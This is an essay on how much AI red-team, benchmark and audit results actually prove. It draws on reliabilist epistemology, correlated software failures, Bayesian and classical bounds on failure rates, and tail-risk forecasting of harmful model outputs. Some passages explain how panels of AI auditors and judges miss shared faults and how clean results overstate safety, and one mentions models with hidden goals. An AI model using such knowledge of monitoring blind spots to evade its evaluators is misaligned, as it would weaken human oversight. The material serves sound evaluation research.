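Alston's solution is to look at the psychological mechanism at work. The mechanism responds to only some features of what a person sees, and in Alston's view those features fix the type. If Smith goes by leaf shape, the type includes leaf shape but not the day of the week.

Conee and Feldman answer that mechanisms are nested inside one another. Smith's tendency to call this leaf a maple leaf is part of a tendency to call similar leaves maple leaves, which is part of a tendency to sort trees by shape. They compare this to a pot of water coming to the boil, which is an instance of boiling water at sea level, of boiling water and of boiling a liquid, all of which are physically real. Choosing the narrowest mechanism doesn't help either. In another example of theirs, Jones believes nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides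 by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Since only elms have leaves with exactly those notches, the narrowest mechanism never leads to a false belief, even though the method is nonsense.

Alston's idea works better for tests than for beliefs, because evaluators can write a method down. A protocol that specifies the time limit, tools and techniques removes much of the doubt about which procedure a tester followed, but it doesn't settle the population of targets. For that, Alston relies on "situations of the sort we typically encounter", and accepts that what is typical can change as technology does, which can take only months with chatbots.

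In 2004, James Beebe proposed a statistical solution. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, set it out and then refute it. Beebe starts with types whose members all solve the same information-processing problem, by the same procedure, with the same basic mental equipment. The next step is to divide such a type by any factor that changes its success rate. Factor C matters within type T if

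P(success | T and C) ≠ P(success | T)

Good light affects how reliably someone recognises trees, but the day of the week presumably doesn't. The division continues until no further factor affects reliability, and the relevant type is the broadest uniform group that contains the case.

Beebe's rule fails because any type with a success rate strictly between 0% and 100% can be divided into the runs that succeeded and the runs that failed. A type with a 60% success rate, for example, splits into two groups with rates of 100% and 0%. Because this division changes the rate, the original type was not uniform. The rule can therefore select only types that always succeed or always fail, and it makes every true belief reliable and every false belief unreliable. A red-team session would count as 100% reliable whenever it happened to find something.

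Dutant and Olsson try several repairs. One is to ignore a factor unless it moves the rate across the threshold for calling a process reliable, but dividing by outcome does this. Another is to ignore small changes. This also fails unless "small" includes changes of 50 percentage points, because dividing by outcome moves the rate to 0% or 100%, and every rate is at least 50 points from one of them.

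A better repair restores a condition from Wesley Salmon's work on probability, which Beebe had drawn on. The condition is that the dividing factor must not refer to the outcome. This blocks the trick but leaves a different problem. Suppose Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is bad, but it does well near maples, and being near maples is a factor that changes the success rate without referring to the outcome. The repaired rule may therefore count Smith's belief as reliably formed when it was only lucky. According to Dutant and Olsson, the rule gives the probability that this belief is true in these circumstances, which isn't the same as how well justified it is.

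This objection is serious in epistemology but matters little in testing, where people want to know the probability of success in these particular circumstances. If the red-teamer's crude method happens to suit the bank's chatbot, that is a good reason to expect it to work. Salmon's version is useful advice for evaluators, who should include every factor that changes the success rate and that they can know before the run. But they may not have enough data to follow it, since four yes-or-no factors divide the firm's records into sixteen groups averaging only 20 sessions each.

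Roth and Tolbert show that having many cases also helps to correct models that disagree. Suppose two statistical models predict success rates for thousands of sessions, and both fit the records overall, but on 500 of the sessions one predicts 60% and the other 20%. Those 500 sessions are a new reference class, and the models can't both be right about it. If 250 of the sessions succeeded, the first model was 10 points too high and the second 30 points too low, and their makers can correct both. Repeating this leaves models that rarely differ by much. It doesn't establish the true probability for any one session, and it requires many runs with known outcomes, which AI evaluators mostly have only for systems with planted faults.

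Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that critics of reliabilism can't avoid the generality problem either. Sandra, a doctor, has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree based on blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, because she knows that it makes these judgements more reliably than doctors do. The decision tree's record surely justifies her conclusion. Any plausible theory of justification has to allow for such cases and then explain why that record is the relevant one.

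Bishop doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and showing that everyone has it doesn't make it less serious. But the argument does show that anyone who concludes that a red-team session has no meaningful reliability would have to say the same about Sandra's decision tree and any other appeal to a track record.

In Bishop's other main example, Paula balances her chequebook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying that they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she forms between noon and five. Her optimism is unjustified even though she names the type in advance and knows its record. An evaluator who adds one hard test to a thousand easy ones and quotes the overall success rate makes the same mistake.

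### Letting the claim fix the type

Conee and Feldman describe a case in which the type of process is clear. Jones has an old car and three ways to start it: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key. Only the first two usually work. If Jones jump-starts the car and remarks that the process is reliable, everyone knows he means jump-starting. Conee and Feldman deny that ordinary talk about knowledge is like this, because someone who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside normally has no list of processes in mind.

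A test report can specify which runs count, which ordinary talk leaves open, because people use the report to support a particular claim. The bank wants to know how likely the session was to find such a flaw if its chatbot had one. The relevant runs are therefore sessions in which the kind of tester the firm sent follows the same procedure on similar chatbots that have such a flaw. A manager deciding how to staff future sessions would instead compare success rates by testers' experience. The bank and the manager can give different probabilities of success for the same session without contradicting each other. Baumann defends a contextualist answer of this kind for knowledge in general, and Alston notes that a thermometer's failure on the sun would not refute the claim that it is reliable.

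For tests this is the best answer available, though a philosopher who wants a general theory of knowledge may find it unsatisfying. People still can't choose whatever type they like, because the run must really have been of the type in the claim. They can be wrong about that, as in another of Conee and Feldman's examples, where Jones thinks Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when in fact she recognised its song. A report therefore needs a record of what the tester actually did.

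The red-teaming firm would also have reason to choose a flattering claim. It could quote the 75% figure by mentioning that the chatbot looks up accounts but not that the tester was new. The customer can guard against this by setting the claim before the run and asking for every factor known to affect the rate. If the firm has no records of new testers spending four hours on such chatbots, it should give a range or admit that it doesn't know the rate.

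Even a well-chosen type averages over targets that differ from one another. The average is all that matters for a single run, but it isn't enough when someone runs the test more than once.

### Repeating a method on one target

Suppose method A finds the flaw every time in half of all targets and never finds it in the rest. Method B finds it half the time in every target. Method C finds it 80% of the time in half of the targets and 20% of the time in the others. All three have a 50% chance of success in one run on a randomly chosen target. The table gives the chance that at least one of several runs on the same target succeeds, if those runs are independent.

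| Runs on one target | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.946 |

Ten runs of method A are worth no more than one, while ten runs of method B almost never miss. In general, if p is the chance that one run succeeds on a given target, and E stands for the average over targets, then

P(at least one success in n runs) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

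For a given average p, repetition helps less when p varies between targets than when it is the same for all of them. If we know only that a method works half the time, 1 − 0.5¹⁰ is therefore the best-case probability that at least one of ten applications succeeds.

At 5 mIU/mL of hCG, the MissLan pregnancy test behaves like method A on a target it can't handle, and the ACESO test behaves much like method B. If a pregnant woman with that much hCG took ten MissLan tests, all ten would probably be negative. Ten ACESO tests would give her at least one positive about 999 times in 1,000, provided their errors were independent.

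Evaluators can tell these methods apart by testing each target twice. Out of 100 targets with a flaw, method A would on average succeed both times on 50 and fail both times on 50. Method B would succeed twice on 25, once on 50 and never on 25. For method C, the numbers would be 34, 32 and 34. The share of double successes minus the square of the average success rate gives the variance in success rate between targets, which for method C is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Testing 200 targets once each would take as many runs but couldn't distinguish the methods, because each would succeed about 100 times.

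Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If one run gives a false alarm 2% of the time, at least one of ten independent runs will do so 18% of the time.

When estimating a quantity, the corresponding distinction is between random error and bias. Suppose a model's benchmark score typically varies by 3 points from run to run, and the benchmark also overrates that model by 4 points every time. The typical error of one run is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Averaging nine runs cuts the random part to 1 point, but the total error only falls to √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 4.

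### Combining different methods

When repeating a method no longer helps, a different method might. Suppose two methods each detect a flaw in 70% of the targets that have it. If both miss the same targets, the pair still misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If each method catches everything the other misses, the pair misses none. The pair's detection rate can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

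The standard formula for two such methods, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses, is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In this example, it comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, more than twice the figure for independent methods.

Two methods that share no staff, tools or code can still have correlated misses, because some targets are hard for both. Suppose each method detects 90% of flaws in the easy half of targets and 50% in the hard half, for an overall detection rate of 70%. If the methods succeed independently of each other on any given target, both miss with probability (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 13%, rather than the 0.3² = 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated across all targets. The extra 4 percentage points are the variance of the miss rate between targets, which also makes repeating one method less effective than its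 overall detection rate suggests.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this kind of reasoning for computer programs. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, their key idea was that the demands on a program vary in difficulty. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on a given input. Then two versions developed independently both fail with probability

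E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two independently developed versions of a program both fail on the same input exceeds the square of the average failure rate whenever inputs differ in difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that debugging can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. AI evaluators face a similar risk if they tune all their methods on the same few planted faults.

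### Evidence that failures coincide

Software engineers had a practical reason to study whether failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, all the versions run together, and the system accepts the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one input in a million.

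In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already checked extensively.

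Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. By a rough calculation, even if each of the 21 imperfect programs had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of seeing eight fail at once in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 50,000.

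The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest, which fits the explanation that the problem itself had hard parts. The programmers were students and the program was small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software, let alone to AI evaluation. But the experiment is strong evidence against simply assuming independence.

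Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments counted an output as correct whenever both versions of a program gave it, so errors that the versions shared could go unnoticed. Evaluators who check one AI judge against another and count agreement as accuracy can miss shared errors in the same way.

According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), N versions of a program used to cost around N times as much as one, and people have begun experimenting with the technique again now that language models make programs cheap to write. Ten versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by students at two universities.

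A similar worry applies to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model what happens when auditors share components such as the underlying model, its training data or its tools. They measure the value of a panel by the number of independent auditors whose average verdict would be equally precise. For n auditors whose misses all have correlation ρ with one another, this effective number is

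n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent votes never reaches two, however large the panel. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. By this formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44, even though the judges came from seven model families.

They also borrow a model of common causes from reliability engineering. With probability γ, something the auditors share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. All k auditors on a panel therefore miss a fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. If γ is 0.2 and q is 0.125, one auditor misses 30% of faults, two miss 21%, and ten still miss 20%. Replacing the second auditor with one that also misses 30% of faults, but independently of the first, would reduce the pair's misses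 to 9%. Adding more auditors with the shared weakness could never reduce misses below 20%.

In this example, the correlation between auditors is 0.58, so even an unlimited panel has an effective number of only 1.7. Even this figure overstates how well the panel detects faults. With a 30% miss rate, 1.7 independent auditors would miss about 13% of faults (0.3^1.7), whereas the panel misses 20%. The effective number describes how precise an average is, and it can be misleading when the aim is to detect a fault.

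Ghanem and Al-Bander's results depend on values they chose rather than measured. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, assuming, among other things, that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have a common cause and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. They also treat auditors with no shared components as independent, which they acknowledge is an assumption, since such auditors can still miss the same hard cases. The 9% for a mixed pair is therefore probably optimistic.

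## What a positive result and a clean result show

Someone with a test result usually wants to know how likely the system is to have the fault. After a positive result, that likelihood is the share of systems testing positive that are faulty. It can differ greatly from the detection rate, which is the share of faulty systems that test positive.

### From error rates to the chance of a fault

Suppose 1 system in 20 has a certain fault, and a test for it has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. A laboratory that tests 1,000 such systems can expect these results:

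| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Clean | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 positives come from faulty systems, so a system that tests positive has a 30% chance of being faulty. Most positives are false alarms because there are 19 sound systems for every faulty one. A system with a clean result has a 1.2% chance of being faulty (10 of 865). The positive predictive value is the share of positives that are correct, here 30%, and the negative predictive value is the share of clean results that are correct, here 98.8%.

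The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is faulty divided by its probability if the system is sound. For a positive it is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and for a clean result it is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds of a fault after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds before the test are 1 to 19. A positive result raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of 30%, and a clean result lowers them to about 0.22 to 19, a probability of 1.2%.

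If the fault becomes rarer but the mix of mild and severe cases stays the same, the likelihood ratios don't change. The predictive values change a great deal:

| Share of systems with the fault | Chance of a fault after a positive | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

AI evaluators often don't know which row applies to them. For example, nobody has a trustworthy figure for the share of new models with hidden goals. A report that gives the likelihood ratio lets readers apply their own starting odds, while a predictive value is correct only for readers who accept the starting odds used to calculate it.

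### Severity and prior probability

Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's severity requirement, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would probably have given a worse-fitting result had the claim been false. In the example, a faulty system tests positive 80% of the time, so a clean result supports the claim of soundness with a severity of 0.8. A positive result supports the claim of a fault with a severity of 0.9, because a sound system tests clean 90% of the time.

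Bayesians and error statisticians, as Mayo's school is known, agree that a clean result is worthless if the test could never have found the fault. They disagree about what a positive result shows. To a Bayesian, a fault with a 30% probability is still unlikely, and anyone who treats such positives as proof will be wrong 70% of the time. An error statistician can answer that the 1 in 20 figure describes other systems and doesn't measure how well the test probed this one.

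If a company knows the base rate, ignoring it when deciding whether to scrap a system would be an expensive mistake. The error-statistical reading is more attractive when the base rate is a guess, because severity depends only on the test's error rates.

Error statisticians and Bayesians also disagree about whether a tester's plan affects what a result shows. Suppose a model answers 299 prompts acceptably and fails on the 300th, and the claim is that its failure rate is below 1%. If the tester had planned to use exactly 300 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate would have failed at most once 20% of the time. If the tester had planned to stop at the first failure, such a model would have reached the 300th prompt only 5% of the time. An error statistician therefore considers the claim better tested under the second plan. A Bayesian draws the same conclusion under either plan, because the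 plan doesn't affect how well each possible failure rate predicts the 300 answers.

Classical and Bayesian statisticians both use the word "confidence" but mean different things by it, so their disagreement is easy to miss. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares the two meanings. Classical 95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. Bayesian 95% confidence means that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, given the results and the assessor's prior beliefs. Someone who reads a classical statement as a Bayesian one has assumed a prior without noticing.

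### How much one clean campaign is worth

A clean result can be uninformative even when the detection rate is high. Suppose a red team gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. It then finds nothing in 10% of dangerous models and 15% of acceptable ones, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a quantity called discrimination per trial. If a procedure elicits harm with probability q₁ from a model with elevated risk and q₀ from one with acceptable risk, a clean trial carries

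κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]| bits

of evidence. One bit changes the odds by a factor of two. Here q₁ is the detection rate and q₀ the false-alarm rate.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Clean campaigns | Evidence | Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 0 bits | 1 |

One clean discriminating campaign is stronger evidence than five clean campaigns of the other kind, though both kinds find harm in 90% of dangerous models. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that one campaign, if the question is whether the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000.

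Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula and did not measure them for any real red team. Estimating q₁ requires a reference model known to have the problem. Estimating q₀ is harder, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable and then see how often the procedure reports harm anyway. Evaluators who can only put an upper limit on q₀ can still calculate a minimum for the discrimination, but readers can't calculate the discrimination if evaluators report only how often their attacks succeed.

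### What zero failures in n trials shows

Many safety tests consist of a fixed list of prompts, and the hoped-for result is that the model fails on none of them. If the model fails on each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean sheet on n prompts is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

As with the 600 negative pregnancy tests, the upper bound on p with 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean sheet would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the exact binomial bound:

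p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is close to −np for small p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule gives 30% for 10 trials, compared with the exact 26%, and the difference is negligible with hundreds of trials.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model failed on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%, or about one in 174 prompts. A model with a failure rate just under that bound would fail more than 5,000 times in a million similar requests.

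The next table, also from Kaur, gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes with a clean sheet.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

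A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts therefore has a 59% chance of passing a test the size of AdvBench. A tester would need 2,995 prompts to cut that chance below 5%. The chance that a model that has passed fails once in 1,000 prompts is a different figure, and calculating it requires a prior, as in the first example.

### Kaur's boundary between useful and useless clean sheets

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief about whether a model fails at some rate p or half as often. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports claim that improvement most often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, it is 0.77, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%.

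The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a chosen factor.

| Higher failure rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur's boundary is the failure rate below which a clean result is unconvincing, even from the largest test that testers can run. If they can run 100,000 independent prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds that the problem exists, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

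How much a clean result must reduce the odds that a model is dangerous depends on the starting odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one, and starts from even odds, a clean result has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 100. If the regulator starts from a 1 in 20 chance that the model is dangerous, the same formula requires only 330.

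Kaur's most surprising finding is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. The table compares the two outcomes for 520 prompts.

| Higher failure rate | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
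| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

A positive result and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. Above that threshold, the clean result is stronger evidence. With 100,000 prompts, the threshold falls to about 1 in 144,000.

At a rate of 1%, a model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and at half that rate two or three times, so a single failure, like a clean result, favours the lower rate. Kaur points out that a single failure switches from favouring the higher rate to favouring the lower one at about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only in the narrow range between 0.13% and 0.27%.

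The crossing also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the alternative is a tenth of the failure rate instead of half, the crossing with 520 prompts rises to about 0.25%. If the alternative is a model that never fails, a single genuine failure rules it out, which is stronger evidence than any clean result can provide.

Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. If a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting such an output by mistake, one reproduced finding makes the odds that the model can produce it 100 times higher. A clean result barely changes those odds, since a model that can produce the output but rarely does will usually pass.

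Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites and found that seven had enough prompts that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. None had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 1% failure rate and one with a 0.5% rate. AdvBench had a 22.6% chance, and the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, had a 59.3% chance. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80%, because comparing two uncertain rates takes more data than bounding one.

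Kaur calculated these figures using failure rates assumed from published estimates, and only the number of prompts varies between the suites in the calculation. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The review is useful for judging sample sizes, but it can't show which suite is best.

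### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often write a whole family of prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests. The correction for auditors with shared weaknesses applies here too. It divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this correction is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

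It is easy to confuse the share of prompts that sometimes elicit a harmful response with the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can estimate only the share of prompts.

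When a red-teamer adapts each prompt to the previous answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because its prompts are neither independent nor alike. Another trial requires a new campaign with a different operator or random seed and no information shared between the two.

The bound on the failure rate depends on what counts as one trial. A hundred clean independent prompts would bound the rate at about 3%, while the exact formula gives a bound of 95% for one clean trial. A clean result from a skilled campaign can still be strong evidence, but its strength comes from the campaign's known ability to find faults in other models.

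Even with the right count, a clean result only bounds the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. Extending that bound to real users requires assuming that the test prompts represent theirs, but Kaur found that benchmark prompts differ measurably from ordinary users' requests.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, because regulators wanted critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

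Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because each fix makes the next bug harder to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

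Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in normal use and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough in principle. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no beliefs about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

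t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants a 50% chance of a million more must essentially have believed the program was that reliable before testing it.

Testing has become much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 article looking back on that paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers can simulate very long periods of operation. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is trustworthy and whether the testers can recognise a failure. They also deny having proposed a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

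A developer testing a language model can collect a million answers, but usually needs another model to judge them. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, finding no failures on a million independent prompts puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6 in a million instead of 3. If the judge never recognises a particular kind of failure, the million answers put no bound on how often that kind occurs.

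### Bringing in prior evidence

An engineer may start with more than ignorance, such as knowledge that the same team's earlier products worked well or a proof that part of the program is correct. Littlewood and Strigini found this evidence helpful but limited. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, this is about 92%, which is far from near-certainty. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

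Engineers also rarely have a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Someone might be 80% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses but have no view about how the remaining 20% is distributed. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable complete prior consistent with the stated belief. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cases where testers have seen some failures, which matters for AI systems because they do fail in operation.

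Suppose an assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. With no failures in n independent trials, the least favourable prior puts the good systems exactly at ε, where they look as bad as the belief allows. It puts all the others just above p, where they are as likely as possible to pass. The assessor's confidence in the limit is then at least

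θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and starts out 80% confident that it is at most 1 in 100,000. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises from 80% to 87%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,570 prompts without a failure, or about 5,190 if the prior confidence is only 10%. The classical calculation requires 2,995 regardless of prior belief. Strong prior evidence can therefore halve the amount of testing, but assessors with little prior evidence may need more tests than the classical calculation requires.

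The least favourable prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will handle its next m uses without failing. The prior that produces this probability differs from the one for a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who chooses a cautious prior for one claim and reuses it for another may be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier results showing that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

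An assessor can also gather evidence during a limited release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars. The developer starts with a small deployment to limit possible harm, then expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions. This is sensible for failures a company can survive and learn from, but it can't justify accepting a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe during the trial.

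### Extrapolating from the extreme tail

A clean result does not distinguish a prompt that nearly caused a failure from one that came nowhere close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

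The method relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the negative logarithm of the largest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Their negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, a fall of one third. If the pattern continues, the values are 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. Testers who ran 1,000 queries would almost never see the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries in deployment would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

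Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in their misuse experiments, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for that task, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

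A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is still useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention before release. The experiments' assumptions are a larger concern. The test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, but real users change their behaviour and attackers look for whatever works. The deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. To save computing time, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, though the same information can take many forms. A smaller experiment that sampled complete answers supported the method.

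In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of harmful answers in general instead of fixed sentences. They altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

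They also found that testing only one answer per query can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Paraphrasing one request without changing its meaning raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

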